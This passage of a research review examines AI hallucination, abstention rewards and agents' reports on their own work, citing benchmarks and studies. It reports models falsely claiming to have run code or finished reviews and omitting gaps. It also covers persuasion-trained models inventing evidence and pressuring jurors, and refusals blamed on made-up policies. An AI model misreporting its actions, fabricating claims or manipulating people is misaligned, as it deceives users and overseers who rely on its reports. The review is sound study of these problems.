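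| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

As in OpenAI's earlier figures, GPT-5-mini gave far fewer false answers than the other model when given the question alone, but it was less accurate. When both prompts called for a guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

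The change within GPT-5-mini is more informative than the gap between the models. The new prompt almost eliminated its abstentions. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the added answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when shown the question alone. When GPT-5-mini abstained, it was therefore mostly withholding answers that would have been wrong.

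However, when one added instruction nearly ruled out abstention, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave almost the same share of false answers. On these questions, GPT-5-mini's advantage comes almost entirely from abstaining when it would otherwise guess. Whatever OpenAI changed in training reduced its false answers without removing their cause.

The two GPT-5-mini runs differed only in their prompts, so that comparison is controlled. The comparison with o4-mini is only observational, because the two models differ in many ways besides any credit they may have received for abstaining.

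### A public test that penalizes errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark applies a penalty of this kind to most leading models. Its original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models must answer without search or other tools. The prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. The net score is again right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions.

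To calculate the benchmark's hallucination rate, take the questions on which a model was wrong, abstained or gave a partly correct answer, and find the share on which it was wrong. In November 2025, for example, GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the other 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested scored above zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. Most scored below zero, even though the prompt stated that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. The researchers had selected difficult questions, partly by testing them on leading models, and this lowered the scores.

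The table shows how some models compare. The shares of wrong answers, and the hallucination rates marked "about", follow from the other published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | about 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% |
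| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained unprompted, while Claude Opus 4.5 often did. The same difference appears here, even though both models received the same advice to admit ignorance, so a general instruction evidently leaves much of the difference between models in place. Gemini 3 Pro still had the higher net score because it answered more questions correctly.

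### The models of autumn 2026

Newer models have not moved steadily toward abstaining. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at the highest reasoning setting fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A model can therefore become both less prone to guess and more accurate between releases, although this comparison can't show how accurate GPT-6 Astra would have been if it had guessed as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

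Some of Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, answer more readily than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026). Compared with Fable 5, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so its net score stayed the same. This is what one would expect from a model that answers somewhat more readily but is no better at recognizing doubtful answers.

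Models with similar net scores can also behave very differently. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a best score of 44 and Fable 5.1 a score of 43, although Fable 5.1 was much more likely to guess when it lacked the answer.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a revised set of 3,000, removing questions that had become too easy. The new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. On the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies wrong answers to about 12% of questions. It still gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

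Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for their predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A change in the question set is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The Gemini 4 models must be wrong on fewer than 5% of all questions, less than half of Fable 5.2's share. But their net scores are no higher than 64, so they can be right on at most about 66%, at least 12 points below Fable 5.2. That gap may include both questions they could have answered correctly but declined and questions they could not have answered correctly.

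A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, the next lowest after the two Gemini models.

### Penalties in a headline score

Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate hallucination test changes little as long as developers compete mainly on accuracy. One widely used overall ranking now gives some credit for avoiding hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

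This combination can discourage guessing more than the net score does. Suppose a model is right on 79% of questions, wrong on 12% and abstains on 9%, close to Fable 5.2's results. It earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in all. If it answers another 1% of the questions instead of abstaining and gets them wrong, its score drops to 9.80. If it gets them right, its score still drops, to 10.00, because the same number of errors is now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. At this point, the formula gives the model no reason to answer when in doubt.

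The same index gives a weight of 10% to HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning that counts only right answers, so guessing can still raise a model's score there. To get the highest overall score, a developer would need either a model that can identify which kind of test it is taking or a prompt that states the scoring rule.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

The leading laboratories have published much more about how often their models abstain than about whether training rewards them for it. OpenAI's clearest statement is in the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A ternary reward would follow that order, but Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. If a right answer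 earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, penalties of 0.1 and 10 for a wrong answer both fit the ranking, but a model should answer when it is more than 9% confident under the first and only when it is more than 91% confident under the second.

Anthropic reports in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. These are outcomes of training, and they don't show which reward produced them.

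The companies' own hallucination figures don't supply the missing evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance. Neither figure for GPT-6 Astra is comparable with its 51% on AA-Omniscience, a different test whose hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the calculation.

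Google's stated policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. If it followed that policy for the Gemini 4 models, a deliberate penalty for false statements in their reasoning traces can't explain their low hallucination rate. Credit for abstaining could explain it, but so could supervised examples of admitting ignorance, since Zhai and colleagues found that even a few worked examples in a prompt can make a model abstain far more often.

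## Do the results carry over to agents that use tools and report their own actions?

Most experiments so far used short questions with one checkable answer. Many models now work as agents that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line, and then report what they did. These reports can contain a different kind of fabrication, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed" from an agent that never ran them.

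A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know can only guess or abstain. An agent's tool calls and their results, however, normally remain in its context, the text it can read as it writes. If an agent says it ran the tests but its context contains no test run, the claim is almost certainly false, and the agent could find this out by checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: researchers judge a hallucination against the input or knowledge of the world, but they can judge an "overclaim" against the agent's own tool records.

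Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough to fit in the models' context. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 53% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in only 20%. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so losing track of a few files can't be the main cause of the false claims. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

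In ordinary use, false reports are still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Some of these claims resemble guesses. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but the new code discarded every instruction to create them. The agent had made the change but was wrong about its effect, and it could have said that the effect was untested.

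### The case of o3

The best-known early example is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce. They tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without a code tool. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". In another conversation, it said it had used a program to check that a number was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, it blamed a copying error.

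Chowdhury and colleagues proposed several causes. Some could affect any language model, such as hallucination from pretraining, a tendency to go along with a user who assumes that a tool exists, and human graders who can't verify a claim of tool use. Others were more specific to reasoning models. Rewarding only correct outcomes may encourage blind guessing, which is the guessing explanation. Pretending to run code may also have helped the model reach right answers on some training tasks. This is close to the trace-habit explanation, because a pretended calculation that precedes a right answer gets reinforced along with it.

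They also noted that OpenAI's system removed the reasoning traces of earlier turns from the context, so o3 could no longer read its own reasoning when a user asked how it had reached an answer. The honest reply is then a form of abstention, because the remaining record doesn't show how the model got there. But the missing trace can't explain why the model claimed to own a laptop. Transluce had no access to the training process, so all of these causes were hypotheses.

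### Inventing tools after training on mathematics

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training itself makes models invent tools. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two tasks built around 296 tools. In one, the user asks for something that requires a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, but the prompt provides no tools. In the other, the prompt provides only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing. A language model judges whether the response instead invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

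The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model became more accurate at mathematics, it invented or misused tools more often in both tasks.

This effect could arise because the training gives no credit for abstaining. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so a refusal never earns a point. Song and colleagues found that training on solvable problems makes models refuse less elsewhere. However, if a model rarely refuses school mathematics problems, GRPO has few refusals to discourage. The effect on tool requests would then have to come indirectly, from training on problems the model was already answering.

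In another experiment, Yin and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning from that of the reward. They trained two copies of the same model to use tools, with identical data, rewards and settings. One copy called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning first. The table shows how often each copy invented or misused a tool.

| Training | No tool provided | Irrelevant tool provided | Score on the training task |
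|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning, then tool use | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Both copies had the same reward, so a lack of credit for declining can't by itself explain why the copy trained with reasoning invented tools more than twice as often as the other when the prompt provided none. Something about training with reasoning also matters. But the reasoning copy learned the task much better, so training reinforced more of its successful tool calls. Comparing the copies at equal task scores would show how much of the gap comes from reasoning and how much from practice at calling tools.

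Yin and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in trained Qwen3 models, which leaves their parameters unchanged. When a request came with an irrelevant tool, the 8B model invented or misused a tool 56.8% of the time with reasoning on and 36.2% with it off. When the prompt provided no tools, the rates differed by only about four requests (5.4% against 4.1%). Reasoning before answering can therefore make a model invent or misuse tools more often without any change in training.

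A changed habit explains these results better than missing credit alone, but it may not be the habit that the trace-habit explanation describes. A model that has practiced reasoning and then calling a tool may do the same when no tool exists. To show that false statements in the traces contributed, the researchers would have had to count those statements during training and vary how often they earned a reward. The study did find that mathematics training changed the model's internal processing of tool requests much more than its processing of mathematics, but it did not show that this change caused the inventions.

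In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that the underlying problem is nevertheless missing abstention. Ravikumar groups Yin and colleagues' findings with a study of how models edit sensitive text and a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem concerns idealized systems that answer consistently however a question is worded. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems. It can avoid this only by working out, at least implicitly, when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't claim that the theorem applies directly to current language models, but argues that training that doesn't reward declining teaches them to answer every time, and that this habit carries over to requests they should decline.

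That is a plausible account of the GSM8K result, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two copies in the table. Ravikumar says the argument would be refuted by a single method that fixes invented tools, the editing failures and the loss of abstention after reasoning training, all without any form of abstention. That condition would be very hard to meet, because the only right response on SimpleToolHalluBench is to decline. Any successful remedy will therefore look like better abstention, whatever caused the model to invent tools.

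Yin and colleagues tried to restore honest refusals with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over another. In pairs where the tool was missing, the preferred response stated this and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. In pairs where the tool was available, the preferred response used it. After this training, the reasoning copy's rate of invention when no tool was provided fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the rate before any tool training. Its task score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. An instruction in the prompt to use only the tools provided lowered the rate of invention by less than three percentage points.

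### Credit for refusing in search agents

Search agents offer a more direct test of credit for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues tried giving their Wikipedia-searching agent fixed credits for abstaining, which reduced false answers but also considerably reduced correct ones. Their main method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), instead gives more credit for abstaining on questions that the agent is unlikely to get right.

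They first ran a version of the agent that doesn't abstain on every training question and recorded its success rate, p, setting any rate below 5% to 5%. In the training that followed, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal started from a credit of

1 − p^γ.

The researchers call γ the "courage" factor. Refusing a question with a 20% success rate earns 0.8 at γ = 1 but only 0.28 at γ = 0.2, so the lower γ gives the agent more reason to keep searching. Answering has the higher expected reward when the success rate p is greater than 1 − p^γ, which means above 50% for γ = 1 and above about 25% for γ = 0.2.

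AWA-RL then adjusts the credit according to how often the agent refuses. The researchers calculate an expected refusal rate from the success rates and γ. If the agent refuses more than expected, the credit falls, reaching −1 when it refuses everything. If it refuses less, the credit rises, up to 1. For example, if the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 60% of the time, a credit of 0.28 becomes −0.36, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. In a group with seven refusals and one wrong answer, GRPO now makes answering more likely, which counteracts the drift toward refusing everything.

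The table gives average results on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue for an agent that had first imitated 5,000 worked examples. The thresholds don't include the adjustment for the refusal rate. The last column shows how many of the answers the agent gave up at each step were right.

| γ | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Right among answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 98.8% | |
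| 0.125 | 19% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 87.5% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 80.8% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 21.0% | 69.4% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 61.7% | 34% |

At γ = 0.2, the agent gave about a third fewer false answers than with no credit and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy. As in TruthRL, the share of given-up answers that were right roughly follows the thresholds, which the guessing explanation predicts. The last two steps miss the expected ranges by a few points, which is unsurprising for separate training runs. Because AWA-RL steers the agent toward a set refusal rate, we can learn more about the agent's judgment from which answers it gives up than from how many.

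Tying the credit to difficulty helped most when the agent refused relatively little. A fixed credit of 0.2 produced almost the same share of wrong answers as γ = 0.2 (27.3%), but the share of right answers was only 48.8%. At higher refusal rates, the advantage mostly disappeared. With γ = 1, the agent gave 2.0 more right answers per hundred questions than with a fixed credit of 0.6, but also 1.8 more wrong ones.

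The difference was much larger for an agent trained without the worked examples. A fixed credit of 0.05 for refusing led it to refuse 99.9% of the questions. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, it still answered most questions, getting 45.9% right and 29.5% wrong. When refusing earned nothing, it got 49.3% right and 49.0% wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping binary grading and mixing unanswerable questions into the training set. When these made up 30% of the set, the agent without worked examples refused 52% of the test questions, while the agent with worked examples refused 2%. An agent's initial behavior can evidently matter as much as the training questions.

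AWA-RL shows that credit for abstaining can work for a model that uses tools over several steps. But the false answers it reduced were claims about the world, and the experiment did not measure whether the agent ever reported a search it hadn't made.

### When false claims persuade

A model may also fabricate because the false claim influences whoever reads it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a separate model could identify claims with no basis in it. Another model played a juror, and the prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds, plus a small formatting bonus.

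The prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps when facing a juror who started at 10%. They also invented more claims in two settings outside their training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. This is strong evidence that a reward can increase fabrication, because the models rarely invented claims until they were rewarded for an outcome that false claims help to achieve. But the reward never measured correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that binary grading has the same effect.

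The researchers then showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case, either outside the trial or in the prosecutor's role at the point just before the claim appeared. The models recognized some of the claims as false and accepted others as true. Wei, Desai and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of deception and honest error. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting the invented claims, even though the claims became easier to spot, and they made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role. Calling the recognized claims deception may go too far, since a model that rejects a claim when asked may not have checked it while writing.

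A reward for abstaining would address only some of these claims, mainly those the model is unsure about. Suppose a model acting as prosecutor earns credit for admitting that the evidence doesn't settle a point, and the credit is large enough that a claim is worth making only if it is at least 75% likely to be true. A model that is 95% sure of an invented claim will still make it. And if the main reward still depends on persuading the juror, the model may make a claim it knows is false, because persuasion earns more than admitting that the evidence is inconclusive.

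Extra training made the models almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but they used about as many dishonest or manipulative tactics as before. Subtracting 0.3 points for each type of such tactic reduced the average number by more than half. Most of that drop came from coercive tactics, such as pressuring the juror, while false or distorted claims were harder to remove. The penalized models were also less persuasive than those trained on persuasion alone.

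### Rewarding an agent for admitting failure

When an agent reports on its own work, the natural counterpart of "I don't know" is "I didn't finish". Whether this admission scores better than a false claim of success depends mainly on how often the grader detects false claims. Suppose a false claim scores 1 point if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader detects it, while an honest admission scores 0.5. If the grader detects 30% of false claims, a false claim scores 0.7 on average, which is more than the admission. If it detects 60%, a false claim averages only 0.4. The chance that the grader accepts a false claim therefore matters here in the way that the model's chance of being right matters for a factual question. A developer can reduce the chance of acceptance by checking the report against the tool records.

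Some training setups don't check agents' reports at all. *EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on improving training environments for agents, describes two attempts at delivering audio clips. In both, a tool rejected the first delivery because the agent lacked permission. One agent acknowledged the error, and the other claimed it had delivered the clips. Both later obtained permission and delivered them, and both received full reward because the checker tested only the final state. Training therefore reinforces the false claim as strongly as the honest report. The trace-habit explanation describes the same mechanism, except that here the unpunished statement appears in a message to the user instead of a reasoning trace.

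According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On coding tasks of this kind, 17% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 47% for o3. The shares were 11% and 61% with broken browsing tools, and 9% and 87% on questions about missing images. The reward may well have helped, but the two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much.

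Later OpenAI models did poorly on the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues. In 93.6% of their incomplete runs, the three GPT-5.6 models either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This doesn't show that the reward failed, since OpenAI may have changed its training in the meantime. The file reviews were also a different kind of task, tedious but possible, and a model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped early.

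Models' honesty also depends on how clearly a tool signals failure. Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tool results that couldn't answer the user's question. No responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were dishonest when it reported "ok" and returned an empty, outdated or corrupted value. OpenAI simulated only the more obvious kinds of failure, by disabling tools or making them return error codes. Sethi and Paturi also counted a refusal as dishonest if the model blamed an invented policy or limitation. A reward that gives credit for any refusal would reinforce those fabrications.

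Penalizing only false claims has a different weakness, because an agent can avoid the penalty by leaving things out. In the file reviews, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed complete coverage in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the missing files in 54. A grader also can't judge a report's accuracy by whether the task succeeded because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately.

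No published experiment appears to have trained two copies of an agent that differ only in how much credit they got for admitting failure, so the prediction that such credit would make agents claim fewer actions they didn't take is untested. A suitable experiment would include both impossible tasks and tasks that are long but possible, and would separately count completed tasks, honest admissions of failure, silent omissions and false claims.
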